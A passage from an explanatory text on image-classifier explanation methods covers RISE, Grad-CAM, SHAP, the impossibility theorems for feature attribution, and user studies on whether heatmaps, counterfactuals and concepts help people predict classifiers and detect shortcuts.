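A two-region example shows the problem. Suppose three classifiers depend only on regions A and B of a photograph, and RISE leaves each region visible with probability 0.5, independently of the other. The "either" model outputs 1 if at least one region is visible, and the "both" model outputs 1 only if both are. The "half each" model adds 0.5 to its output for each visible region.

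| Visible regions | Either | Half each | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four rows are equally likely. The RISE value of A is the average output over the two rows in which A is visible, and B gets the same value by symmetry. A pixel elsewhere in the photograph gets the average output over all four rows.

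| | Either | Half each | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE value of A and B | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| RISE value elsewhere | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A and B, rescaled for display | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Elsewhere, rescaled for display | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output if only A is hidden | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The displayed maps are identical, but hiding A has no effect on the "either" model, halves the output of the "half each" model and reduces the output of the "both" model to 0.

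The original RISE values do differ between the models before rescaling. But in a real photograph, those values also depend on how many other regions matter and how the classifier reacts to masked images, so a value of 0.75 has no fixed meaning. The formula that Koprolin and colleagues used for weather maps subtracts the average output with a pixel hidden from the average with it visible. It can't distinguish the three models even before rescaling, because it gives A and B a value of 0.5 and everything else 0 in each.

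The maps match because RISE averages the effect of A over masks that show B and masks that hide it. A changes the output only when B is hidden in the "either" model and only when B is visible in the "both" model, so its average effect is 0.5 in each. But a person who wants to know what would happen if A alone disappeared needs only its effect when B is visible.

CAM has a similar problem because its map leaves out the bias. If regions A and B each add 6 to a score that must exceed 0, either region is enough when the bias is −5, but both are needed when it is −11.

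### Effects relative to the fill

RISE does better with additive models such as "half each", in which the effect of one region doesn't depend on the others. Let $c_i$ be the amount by which region $i$ raises the output compared with the fill that replaces it, $p$ the probability that the region is visible, and $\bar{f}$ the average output over all masks. The RISE value of the region is then

$$S(i) = \bar{f} + (1 - p)\, c_i$$

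When $p$ is 0.5, the region's value exceeds that of an irrelevant pixel by half the effect of hiding the region. RISE therefore ranks regions correctly by the effect of replacing them with the fill, but other replacements may have quite different effects.

Suppose a classifier recognises black cats. In one photograph, the black coat adds 5 to the score, the eyes add 2 and the grass adds 1. Covering any of these regions with white removes its contribution. Covering the eyes or the grass with black also removes its contribution, but covering the coat with black leaves the 5 points in place because the coat is still black.

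| Region | Contribution | RISE value, black fill | RISE value, white fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat | 5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Eyes | 2 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Grass | 1 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Elsewhere | 0 | 6.5 | 4 |

With black masks, the coat gets the same value as irrelevant pixels, although it supplies 5 of the 8 points. The map correctly predicts that blacking out the coat would change nothing. But someone asking how the classifier would respond to a ginger cat could wrongly conclude that the coat doesn't matter.

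Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that removing pixels can also create false evidence. For example, an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background may look like a balloon. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists the definition of a feature's "presence" as one of the mathematical choices that differ between methods and that users rarely see.

### Photographs with several sufficient regions

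The "either" pattern also occurs in real photographs. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into 49 patches. They searched for small sets of patches that let a VGG network keep at least 90 per cent of its original confidence when all the other patches were blacked out. A set counted only if no smaller part of it met the same threshold.

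About 80 per cent of the images had a sufficient set of ten patches or fewer, but the ten patches that Grad-CAM ranked highest were sufficient for only about half of the images. When the sets could not overlap, the widest search found one set in 79 per cent of images and two to four in 18 per cent. The paper also reports an average of 1.87 sets per image, which is hard to reconcile with these percentages. When two sets could share one patch, 31 per cent of images had two to five sets. The "either" pattern is therefore fairly common but not typical, at least for this network and this fill.

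Shitole and colleagues then tested whether people could predict the effect of hiding part of an image. They showed 60 engineering students ten photographs, each with two partly covered versions, and asked which version the network would score higher for the original class. Some students had a heatmap from Grad-CAM or a similar method, I-GOS. Others had a structured attention graph, which shows up to three sufficient sets and how the network's confidence falls as patches are removed from them.

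| Explanation | Average correct out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 5.3 |
| I-GOS | 5.4 |
| Structured attention graph | 8.6 |

Guessing would give 5, so the heatmaps were almost useless for this task. A follow-up paper, *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), says that the study used images with multiple explanations, which are the hardest case for a single heatmap. The study therefore doesn't show how heatmaps would do on images with only one sufficient region. The graphs also showed the network's confidence on partly covered images, so they came close to giving students the answers. That advantage is fair because the task requires this information.

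### The impossibility theorems

The examples above concern particular models, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result about methods that score the importance of each input feature. In an image, a feature is usually a pixel. The paper uses "counterfactual model behaviour" to mean what a model does when a feature takes other values near its current one.

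Their theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions $\Phi_j$ add up to the difference between the model's output on the input $x$ and its average output on the baseline, which here can be a whole set of reference inputs $\mu$:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)]$$

A method is linear if a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own function whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. Both properties sound desirable, and supporters often cite them as reasons to trust a method.

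An example with a single feature shows why they aren't enough. The feature is the brightness of one pixel, which is currently 0.5, and the baseline is black. The table gives the outputs of two models at four brightness levels.

| Brightness | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 (current) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Every complete method must give the pixel an attribution of 1 − 0 = 1 in both models. But brightening the pixel raises the output of model P and lowers that of model Q. The attribution depends on the difference from black, while the effect of brightening depends on how the model behaves near 0.5. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any attribution and any behaviour near the current value, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one that has both.

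They state the consequence as a hypothesis test. A user wants to decide between two possibilities, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls with this feature", and applies some rule to the attribution. Specificity is the rule's lowest probability of accepting the first possibility in any model for which it is true. Sensitivity is its lowest probability of accepting the second in any model for which that is true. For every complete and linear method and every rule,

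$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1$$

Under the theorem, no rule based on the attribution alone can guarantee better results than a coin flip, which has a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5. The theorem requires that the baseline include values outside the range in question and that the class of models contain certain piecewise-linear functions. Moderately large ReLU networks meet the second condition. The theorem also extends to groups of features, such as the pixels of a region.

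This limitation affects two practical tasks, recourse and finding spurious features. In recourse, a person wants to know how to change an input to get a different decision. A loan applicant can't infer from a positive attribution for income that a higher income would help. When looking for a spurious feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray, an attribution of zero doesn't show that the classifier ignores the watermark, and a large one doesn't show that changing the watermark slightly would affect the output.

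The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that attributions are wrong half the time in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this by showing that errors are also common in a much simpler class of models that isn't specially constructed, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, where $a$ is random. For certain baselines, the sign of any complete and linear attribution disagrees with the direction the output is moving in 25 to 50 per cent of these models.

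### What the theorems cover

Integrated Gradients is linear and, under mild conditions, complete. The commonly used version of SHAP is also linear and complete. It averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which features could be added to the baseline. If A and B are its features and the fill is its baseline, SHAP gives each feature 0.5 in the "either", "half each" and "both" models from the start of this section, so it also fails to distinguish them.

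The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM or RISE, because their values need not add up to a difference in output. For Grad-CAM, this is partly because the ReLU discards negative values. Subtracting the average score with the pixel hidden doesn't fix the problem for RISE. If a model needs three regions at once, each gets 0.25, and the total is 0.75 instead of 1. The theorem also doesn't cover Boundary-based Integrated Gradient, because its baseline depends on the model.

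The theorem doesn't cover RISE or CAM-based maps, but that doesn't make them reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues list RISE among the methods that do better than SHAP and Integrated Gradients on many tasks in experiments but lack a mathematical account of when they work. The case against using RISE and CAM-based maps to predict changes rests on examples such as "either" and "both". They prove that the same map can fit models that react differently, but they don't show how often this happens.

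### Tests on trained networks

Attributions might be more useful for trained networks than the theorem suggests, because a trained network isn't an arbitrary function. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10). They trained ten networks for each dataset and sampled 20 test examples. To find the true effect of a feature, they varied it by up to 10 per cent of its range in each direction and ran the network each time. They then checked whether attributions could predict if raising the feature was better than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to it.

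SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. On some tabular data, plain gradients and two other local methods did much better. This makes sense because a gradient describes how the model's output changes near the current input and doesn't depend on a distant baseline. On the image datasets, every method was close to guessing.

The image results are limited evidence about heatmaps. The tests did not include Grad-CAM or RISE, and they changed one pixel at a time, whereas heatmap users care about whole regions. Changing one pixel usually has a tiny effect, and when the change was smaller than 1 per cent of the range, the computed output sometimes did not change at all.

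### Running the model on the changed image

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach, which is to define the change of interest and run the model on changed inputs. To test whether a model is sensitive to one feature, they draw $n$ random values for it and check whether the output changes enough on at least one of them. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of change in the feature, the feature can move by up to $\delta$, and the smallest effect that matters is $\varepsilon$. The test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

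$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

For an effect of 0.01, a range of 0.05 and $L = 1$, the fraction is 0.4. Five runs therefore give a sensitivity of 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92 per cent.

The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that ten pixels of a watermark would take roughly 20,000 runs to reach a sensitivity of over 90 per cent. If the same pattern continues, 20 pixels would take about 200 million. They concede that the method is inefficient for models with more structure. It also requires a known limit $L$.

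Searching through every combination of small changes takes this much computation, but answering a specific question takes much less. To find out whether hiding A changes the answer, a developer can hide A and run the classifier once. Four runs, one for each row of the first table in this section, are enough to tell the "either", "half each" and "both" models apart. Ten regions have 1,024 combinations, still fewer than the 4,000 masks that RISE used for VGG-16.

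A developer can use an attention map to help choose which regions to test, but still has to choose what to fill them with, and the result applies only to that fill. Filling the black cat's coat with black would give a different answer from filling it with ginger, though each answer would be correct for the fill used.

### Do boundary and counterfactual methods do better?

Counterfactual methods already include a test of this kind, because they run the classifier on the altered image to confirm that the label has changed. A search for the fewest regions to remove would return A and B together for the "either" model but only one of them for the "both" model, so it would distinguish two models that have the same heatmap.

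A single counterfactual would still leave much unanswered. If the counterfactual for the "both" model removes A, the user doesn't learn that removing B would also work, which is one reason to generate several counterfactuals. If a search returns an image without A and B, the user can't conclude that both had to be removed unless the search also tried removing each one alone. Neither image shows what would happen if A became darker or moved to the left.

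A boundary method that finds the exact margin can support a wider claim, that no shorter change of any kind would alter the label. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call the nearest differently classified input a "strong" counterfactual because it carries this guarantee. They call any input with a different label a "weak" counterfactual, and point out that practical algorithms return only weak ones, which give just an upper bound on the margin.

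Even an exact margin applies only to very small changes to an image. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Paiton and colleagues tested, the margin was nearly always below 0.25. Hiding an 8 by 8 block of a CIFAR-10 image changes 192 values. If each changes by 0.5, the total change has a length of about 6.9, nearly 28 times 0.25. A user therefore can't tell from the margin whether hiding the block would change the label.

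Evidence on whether counterfactual images help people make such predictions is limited. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) found only a few papers that tested counterfactual explanations of images on users.

### Replies and later results

One reply to the impossibility theorem is to give up completeness. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the usual requirements are too restrictive. They show that completeness, linearity and the rule that a feature with no effect gets zero together largely force a method to multiply each feature's distance from the baseline by a gradient. The attribution can differ from this product only to the extent that the model is curved. They keep linearity, define attributions for very simple functions and build the attributions of complex models from those.

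The theorem doesn't cover methods that drop completeness, but that doesn't mean those methods can predict the effects of changes. Several methods that fit this framework fix one feature and average the output over the others. RISE's formula has the same form, and RISE can't distinguish the "either" model from the "both" model once the map is rescaled. Taimeskhanov and Garreau also note that a choice that works well for all possible models is generally not feasible, so they suggest judging attributions on specific classes of models.

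*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when features are correlated, models that perform almost equally well can rely on different ones, so their feature rankings can conflict. A ranking from one model therefore may not hold for another. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues instead concerns changes to the input of a single model.

Günther and colleagues raise similar doubts about gradients and counterfactuals. They start with the set of models consistent with what a user already knows and the model's prediction for one input. They call an explanation "informative" if it makes this set less complex, measured by how well the models in it can fit random labels. If the user knows only that the model is differentiable, a gradient is not informative, because any differentiable model can be altered in a tiny neighbourhood of the input to have the required gradient without changing elsewhere.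 Counterfactuals are not informative in this setting either.

A counterfactual can describe a region instead of one point if there is a limit on how fast the model's output can change. Suppose the score can change by at most 4 per unit of distance, and a counterfactual has a score of −2, where 0 is the boundary. Every input less than 0.5 away from it must then have the same label. Gradients require a stronger condition, which also limits how fast the gradient itself can change. Adversarial training tends to bring image classifiers closer to meeting these conditions, but ordinary networks may not meet either one in a useful form.

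These proofs are for tabular data, and Günther and colleagues leave a close study of image classifiers to future work. Like the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, the proofs depend on how much the user already knows about the model. A developer could supply some of the missing knowledge by disclosing a limit on how fast the model's output can change as its input changes, or by showing that an explanation stays nearly the same throughout a stated neighbourhood of the input. Günther and colleagues doubt that explanations of single predictions would be appropriate without this information under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which establishes a right to an explanation.

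## Which explanations expose shortcuts and help people predict a model

Someone who studies many explanations of a model might work out the rule it follows and predict its answers on new images, even though a single explanation may reveal little. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 1,150 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. After screening, about 240 people remained for each of three tasks. The study compared six kinds of attention map, including Grad-CAM but not RISE.

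### Predicting a classifier from its explanations

Each participant studied one classifier that chose between two classes. They first saw five images with the classifier's answers, and most participants also saw a map for each image. They then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images without maps. Each participant completed this cycle three times. Colin and colleagues withheld the maps during the test because a map can reveal the answer. If a heatmap were always bright for "wolf" and dim for "husky", people could predict every answer from it without understanding the classifier.

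The utility score compares people who trained with explanations and people who trained on the same images without them:

$$\text{Utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy after training with explanations}}{\text{accuracy after training without explanations}}$$

A score of 1 means the explanations gave no advantage. In the husky task, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 77.6, 85.7 and 84.1 per cent of the model's answers in the three rounds, compared with 55.7, 66.2 and 62.9 per cent for people who had seen no maps. Dividing the first group's accuracy by the second's gives ratios of 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34. Their average, 1.34, is Grad-CAM's overall score.

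The three tasks were quite different:

- **Husky or wolf.** The classifier had learned from biased photographs and went by the background, such as snow or grass. It was wrong on half of the images shown, so people who simply named the animal would do no better than chance.
- **Leaves.** The classifier separated two plant families that differ in details such as veins and edges, not in overall leaf shape.
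- **Foxes.** A standard ImageNet classifier chose between kit fox and red fox, and again half of the answers shown were wrong.

The accuracy figures below are averages over the three rounds. Occlusion is the tested method most similar to RISE. It hides one patch of the image at a time and records how the output changes.

| Task | Accuracy, no maps | Accuracy, Grad-CAM | Utility, Grad-CAM | Utility, occlusion | Utility, plain gradient |
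|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 82.5% | 1.34 | 1.22 | 1.06 |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 82.6% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| Foxes | 59.9% | 53.7% | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

Grad-CAM's advantage was statistically significant only in the husky task. In the leaf task, the plain gradient and two related methods beat the group without maps, but Grad-CAM did not reliably do so. None of the differences in the fox task were significant, so the score of 0.90 isn't good evidence that Grad-CAM made people worse at the task.

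The highest possible score also differs between the two tasks. People without maps already did fairly well on the leaves, so perfect predictions would have scored only about 1.33 there, compared with 1.63 in the husky task. This difference explains part of the gap between 1.34 and 1.10.

Another group saw maps of the parts of a picture that tend to catch the eye, computed without the classifier. Their utility score in the husky task was 0.95, so Grad-CAM is unlikely to have helped just because a coloured overlay made people pay more attention. The husky result therefore strongly supports attention maps, at least where a classifier relies on the background instead of the object.

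### Why maps failed on the foxes

Colin and colleagues suggest that maps help when it is enough to know where the evidence is. For example, a map that highlights snow instead of the animal reveals the model's rule. But both kinds of fox have ears in the same place, and highlighting the ears doesn't show which of their properties mattered, just as the map of a smiling mouth didn't show which properties of the mouth mattered.

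To test this, they used LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference, to compare the highlighted regions of the two classes. The maps tended to be less useful when the regions looked more alike, and for the foxes the similarity was high with every kind of map.

They also considered two other explanations, that unfaithful maps misled people and that the maps were too complicated to read. The maps that did best on a deletion test were, if anything, slightly less useful. In the husky task the simplest maps were the most useful, but the fox maps were no more complicated than the others. The evidence against unfaithfulness as the cause is weaker, because deletion scores depend heavily on what replaces the deleted pixels.

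The correlation with similarity is suggestive, but it comes from only three tasks, which also differed in other ways. The husky classifier followed a rule that fits in one sentence. The fox classifier came from a network trained on 1,000 classes, and it may have had no rule simple enough for anyone to learn from 15 examples. In that case, even an explanation that described the evidence perfectly might have failed.

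If maps failed on the foxes because they don't show what the evidence is, explanations that do show it should work better. Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used the same utility score to test three concept methods on 465 people: ACE, CRAFT and their own VisionLogic. ACE and CRAFT automatically discover recurring visual patterns. VisionLogic selects a few internal features that are enough to reproduce the prediction. To link a feature to a region of the image, it blurs parts of the image until the feature switches off.

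VisionLogic did significantly better than ACE and CRAFT at telling huskies from wolves and otters from beavers. But on kit foxes and red foxes, none of the three methods beat having no explanation. This counts somewhat against the "where, not what" account, but people without explanations already predicted 86 per cent of the answers in the fox task. The highest possible score was therefore about 1.17, so no method could have helped much.

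### A page of sorted pictures

A developer can also study a classifier without an explanation method, by looking at images and the classifier's answers. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) compared this approach with explanations based on counterfactual images and concepts. The study used pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each built from eight blocks. The animals differ in the position of their legs, but in the training data their colour and the shape of their blocks also helped predict the class, while their posture and the background did not.

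Each of the 240 participants saw one of three displays of 50 images:

- Ordinary images in five columns, sorted from "very certain Peeky" to "very certain Stretchy".
- Counterfactual images that showed an animal changing as the classifier's score rose or fell. The network was invertible, so altered features could be turned back into a picture without a separate image generator.
- Automatically discovered concepts, each shown as a row of example images with the relevant regions highlighted.

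Participants then judged whether each attribute was relevant to the classifier. The table shows the percentage who answered correctly among the 192 people who remained after screening. Legs, colour and block shape were relevant, and background and posture were not.

| Display | Legs | Colour | Block shape | Background | Posture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted images | 85.9% | 59.2% | 93.0% | 95.8% | 70.4% | 80.8% |
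| Counterfactuals | 100% | 82.3% | 90.3% | 79.0% | 71.0% | 84.5% |
| Concepts | 45.8% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% | 32.2% | 32.2% |

Overall, counterfactuals were not significantly better than the sorted images, but they did help people identify the legs and the colour. Colour was the less obvious shortcut, because it predicted the class only where the leg position was ambiguous. Some people who saw the sorted images rejected colour because blue animals appeared in both classes, and they expected a relevant attribute to match the class every time.

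Counterfactuals did worse on the background because the images changed it slightly. Sixt and colleagues used a second network to measure the changes and found that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the animal's colour shifted by 0.44 on average and the background by only 0.045. Still, 21 participants noticed the background changing, and 12 of them concluded that it mattered. Using an invertible network rules out a separate generator as the source of the change, but viewers still have to decide which visible changes are large enough to matter.

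Participants who saw the concept display did worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. More than 80 per cent of them thought the background was relevant. One complained that every image highlighted at least the whole animal, even though the legs were supposed to be the evidence.

This result is weak evidence about TCAV, which starts from concepts that the user has named. The concepts here had no names, correlated only weakly with the class score, and appeared as highlighted regions. Like attention maps, these regions could not separate an animal's colour from the shape of its blocks, because both occupy the same pixels. Sixt and colleagues deliberately chose overlapping attributes to make the task hard for region-based methods, but they did not include a group that saw attention maps.

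The study also shows why a control group that gets no explanation is too weak a baseline if its members see only a few examples. Fifty pictures sorted by the classifier's score are very easy to produce, and neither of the two more elaborate displays clearly beat them.

### Smaller and newer studies

Maps helped much less in an earlier study than in the husky task. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could consult 12 similar examples, including both successes and failures of the network. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps of the examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among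 the pixels.

People with maps predicted 60.7 per cent of the outcomes correctly, compared with 55.1 per cent for people without them. The difference was only just significant, and is less than one extra correct answer in 14. The maps made participants more likely to mention the highlighted image features, but noticing a feature evidently doesn't tell people how the network will weigh it in the next photograph. The students whom Shitole and colleagues tested with Grad-CAM had similar trouble predicting the effect of covering part of an image.

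*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* asked people to create their own counterfactual images by editing misclassified digits and doodles. Their edits were larger than the smallest possible change and brought the drawing closer to a typical member of the other class. This supports showing more than the first image across the decision boundary, as Mirror-CFE does with its full sequence. But the study measured which counterfactuals people produce, and those may not be the ones that best help them predict a classifier.

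Several studies from 2025 and 2026 include human participants, but most ask whether people can understand or like an explanation:

- *ConEx* (2026) asked 58 people to match a highlighted concept with other examples of the same concept and to describe it in a word or two.
- *FaCT* (2025) collected 38 complete responses on how interpretable its concepts were, with and without heatmaps.
- *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) had 65 graduate students rate gradient maps on whether they gave enough information and whether they inspired trust.

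A person could do well on the matching task, or rate a map as fully trustworthy, and still be unable to predict what the classifier will do. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) compared heatmaps, concepts and prototypes, but with only 24 participants and mock-up explanations the researchers had designed. Mock-ups are useful for studying how people read each format, but they can't show whether the format helps people understand a real classifier.

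No study from these two years appears to have compared working attention maps, counterfactual images and concepts on the same prediction task. The best available evidence comes from separate experiments, each with its own classifier, images and participants.

### Shortcuts with a place and shortcuts without one

The husky classifier's shortcut was easy to find on a map because it occupied a separate part of the image, but many shortcuts don't. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) mentions a hip-fracture detection network that relied on the type of scanner. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) includes tissue images whose colour depends on the hospital. If one hospital mostly treats cancer patients and its images look more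 purple, a classifier can learn to treat purple as a sign of cancer.

A third kind of shortcut lies in the same place as the proper evidence. Delzer and Bender also use images of ovarian follicles, the small sacs in which egg cells mature. The number of cell layers shows how mature a follicle is, but mature follicles also tend to be larger. Of the 576 growing follicles, 459 were large, while 776 of the 931 immature ones were small. A map would probably highlight the follicle whether the classifier uses the number of cell layers or the follicle's size.

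The last column of this table gives the map one would expect for each shortcut, assuming the map is faithful.

| Shortcut | Where it is | Expected attention map |
|---|---|---|
| White marker | One corner | The corner |
| Snow | Background | The background, visibly snowy |
| Blurred background | Background | The background, with no sign that blur matters |
| Opacity of a watermark | One corner | The watermark, with no sign that opacity matters |
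| Size of a follicle | Same place as the valid evidence | The follicle |
| Colour cast | Whole image | No distinctive region |

Locating a shortcut is therefore not always enough to identify it. A developer who sees the background highlighted on a map will probably recognise snow as the problem, but may not think of blur.

### The marker in the corner

Maps expose a shortcut most easily when it is a visible marker in the image. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a textbook written largely by an AI model, trains a small network to tell cats from cars using 300 tiny photographs of each. A second network is trained on the same photographs, with a white square of 5 by 5 pixels added to the top left corner of every car photograph. The networks' accuracy on new images shows that the second one learned the shortcut.

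| Network | Accuracy without marker | Accuracy with marker |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary photographs | 86.5% | 83.5% |
| Trained with marked cars | 63.0% | 98.0% |

Birchfield then checks how often a map's brightest point falls inside the marker's square, which covers about 2.4 per cent of the image.

| Network | Test images | Plain gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary photographs | Marked | 0% | 0% |
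| Trained with marked cars | Marked | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with marked cars | Unmarked | 56% | 92% |

Both networks were given images with the same marker, but the Grad-CAM maps peaked there only for the network that depended on it. This is convincing evidence that Grad-CAM wasn't highlighting the white square just because it was conspicuous. The result fits the red-dot experiment, which also used a small mark near the edge.

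The 92 per cent on unmarked images is harder to interpret. Birchfield concludes that Grad-CAM can reveal this shortcut even when the marker is absent, which would be valuable because developers often don't have images that contain the marker. But the corner of an unmarked photograph contains nothing that would indicate a car. The network may have learned to associate an empty corner with cats, or its filters may respond to the edge of the image much as they do to the marker.

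The result could also be a measurement artifact. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so a photograph with no positive evidence for the chosen class gets a map of zeros. When all the values in a grid are equal, common routines for finding the highest one return the first cell, which is in the top left corner. A test with the marker in another corner would help rule this out, but Birchfield doesn't report one.

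Even the clear part of the experiment tests only whether the maps can confirm a known shortcut, because Birchfield knew which square to check. A developer who didn't know would have to notice the bright corner and recognise that it mattered, although that shouldn't be difficult if it appeared in many maps.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo and colleagues tested this distinction directly. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, adding one of three signals to a single class of images: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images from other classes and counted how often the network switched its prediction to the signal's class. They called a network flawed if it switched more than 85 per cent of the time, and sound if it switched less than 10 per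 cent for every signal.

They then compared the explanations of flawed and sound networks in three situations.

1. **The user knows the signal.** They gave a flawed network an image containing the signal and checked whether the explanation pointed to it.
2. **The user doesn't know the signal.** They gave both networks ordinary images. If the explanations look alike, an engineer who has only such images gets no warning.
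3. **The signal is present but the network ignores it.** They checked whether the explanation of a sound network wrongly pointed to the signal.

When the signal was known, gradient-based maps and TCAV could detect the tag and the stripes but were less effective for blur. When it was unknown, none of the methods reliably distinguished a flawed network from a sound one. Gradient maps also raised false alarms by marking the signal in networks that didn't depend on it. The tests did not include Grad-CAM or RISE, so they don't contradict Birchfield's finding that Grad-CAM raised no false alarms, but his 92 per cent on unmarked images looks exceptional in comparison.

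Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Each person rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Different groups saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, or the training images that had most influenced the prediction, while a control group saw only the predictions. The researchers warned half of the participants about possible shortcuts.

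Only TCAV helped people detect the flawed models, and only when they had the warning and the signal was visible. TCAV has an advantage because it lists the suspected concept by name next to its score, but only if someone has thought to test that concept.

One weakness is that people may notice a shortcut and recommend the model anyway. Participants in Sixt and colleagues' pilot studies considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased, so the researchers asked about individual attributes instead. Adebayo and colleagues asked participants to give reasons for their ratings, which partly addresses the problem.

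The researchers advise using maps to check a specific suspicion. To find out whether a network relies on a hospital tag, for example, an engineer should choose X-rays that contain the tag and make a map for the class that the tag is thought to predict. But an engineer with such a specific suspicion could also add or remove the tag and rerun the network, as the researchers did to confirm that their networks were flawed.

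### Sorting maps and judging counterfactuals

Developers who don't already suspect a particular shortcut need a method that can suggest one. Delzer and Bender examine two possible methods, one based on heatmaps and one on counterfactual images.

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) computes heatmaps for a whole dataset and groups similar ones together. In one demonstration, half of the images of the digit 0 were red and all the other digits were white. SpRAy separated the zeros into two groups, one that the network recognised by colour and one that it recognised by shape. Comparing many maps can reveal a difference that would be hard to see in a single map. SpRAy can also group maps computed in the network's deeper layers, where colour and shape may activate separate filters even though they occupy the same pixels. A person still has to work out what the members of each group have in common.

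Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) uses counterfactual images to find a shortcut and train it away.

1. For each training image, generate a counterfactual that the classifier assigns to the other class.
2. Ask an expert whether the class has really changed. Suppose the original shows a serious face, and the counterfactual only makes a watermark bolder. The classifier now answers "smiling", but the expert still sees a serious face.
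3. Add each counterfactual that the expert rejects to the training data, with its original label.
4. Train the classifier on the enlarged dataset, and repeat if necessary.

A low share of counterfactuals accepted by the expert is also a warning sign. If the expert accepts only 30 out of 100, the classifier often changes its answer for reasons unrelated to the task. The expert doesn't need to suspect the watermark beforehand, and the same procedure could reveal a colour cast or a difference in size, as long as the image generator can produce the change.

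Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other ways of correcting a classifier. Two used concept directions like TCAV's to suppress the shortcut, and two rebalanced the training without any explanation method. To make the tests hard, they included a version of each altered dataset in which the shortcut matched the label in 98 per cent of the images. A classifier that used only the shortcut would be 98 per cent accurate on such data but wrong on every exception. Its average accuracy over the four combinations of class and shortcut would be only 50 per cent, so they used that average as their main measure.

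Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others, and CFKD was the most consistent. SpRAy had difficulty with complex shortcuts and with very small groups of exceptions. This also hurt the four rival methods because, unlike CFKD, they need labels showing which images contain the shortcut, and SpRAy had to supply them when there were no manual labels.

The comparison favours counterfactuals over heatmaps for repairing a classifier, but it used heatmaps from LRP and a related method, not Grad-CAM or RISE. Bender helped develop both CFKD and the counterfactual generator it relies on, so replication by another group would be useful. CFKD's results also depend on a reliable judge. An unbiased model can replace the expert in large experiments, but it may detect changes that a tired pathologist would miss.

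Choosing the best version of a repaired classifier was difficult for every method. Each altered dataset had 200 validation images, and with a 98 per cent match only two of them belonged to each group of exceptions. Accuracy on such a group could only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent, so one lucky answer could make a classifier that still relied on the shortcut look much better than it was.
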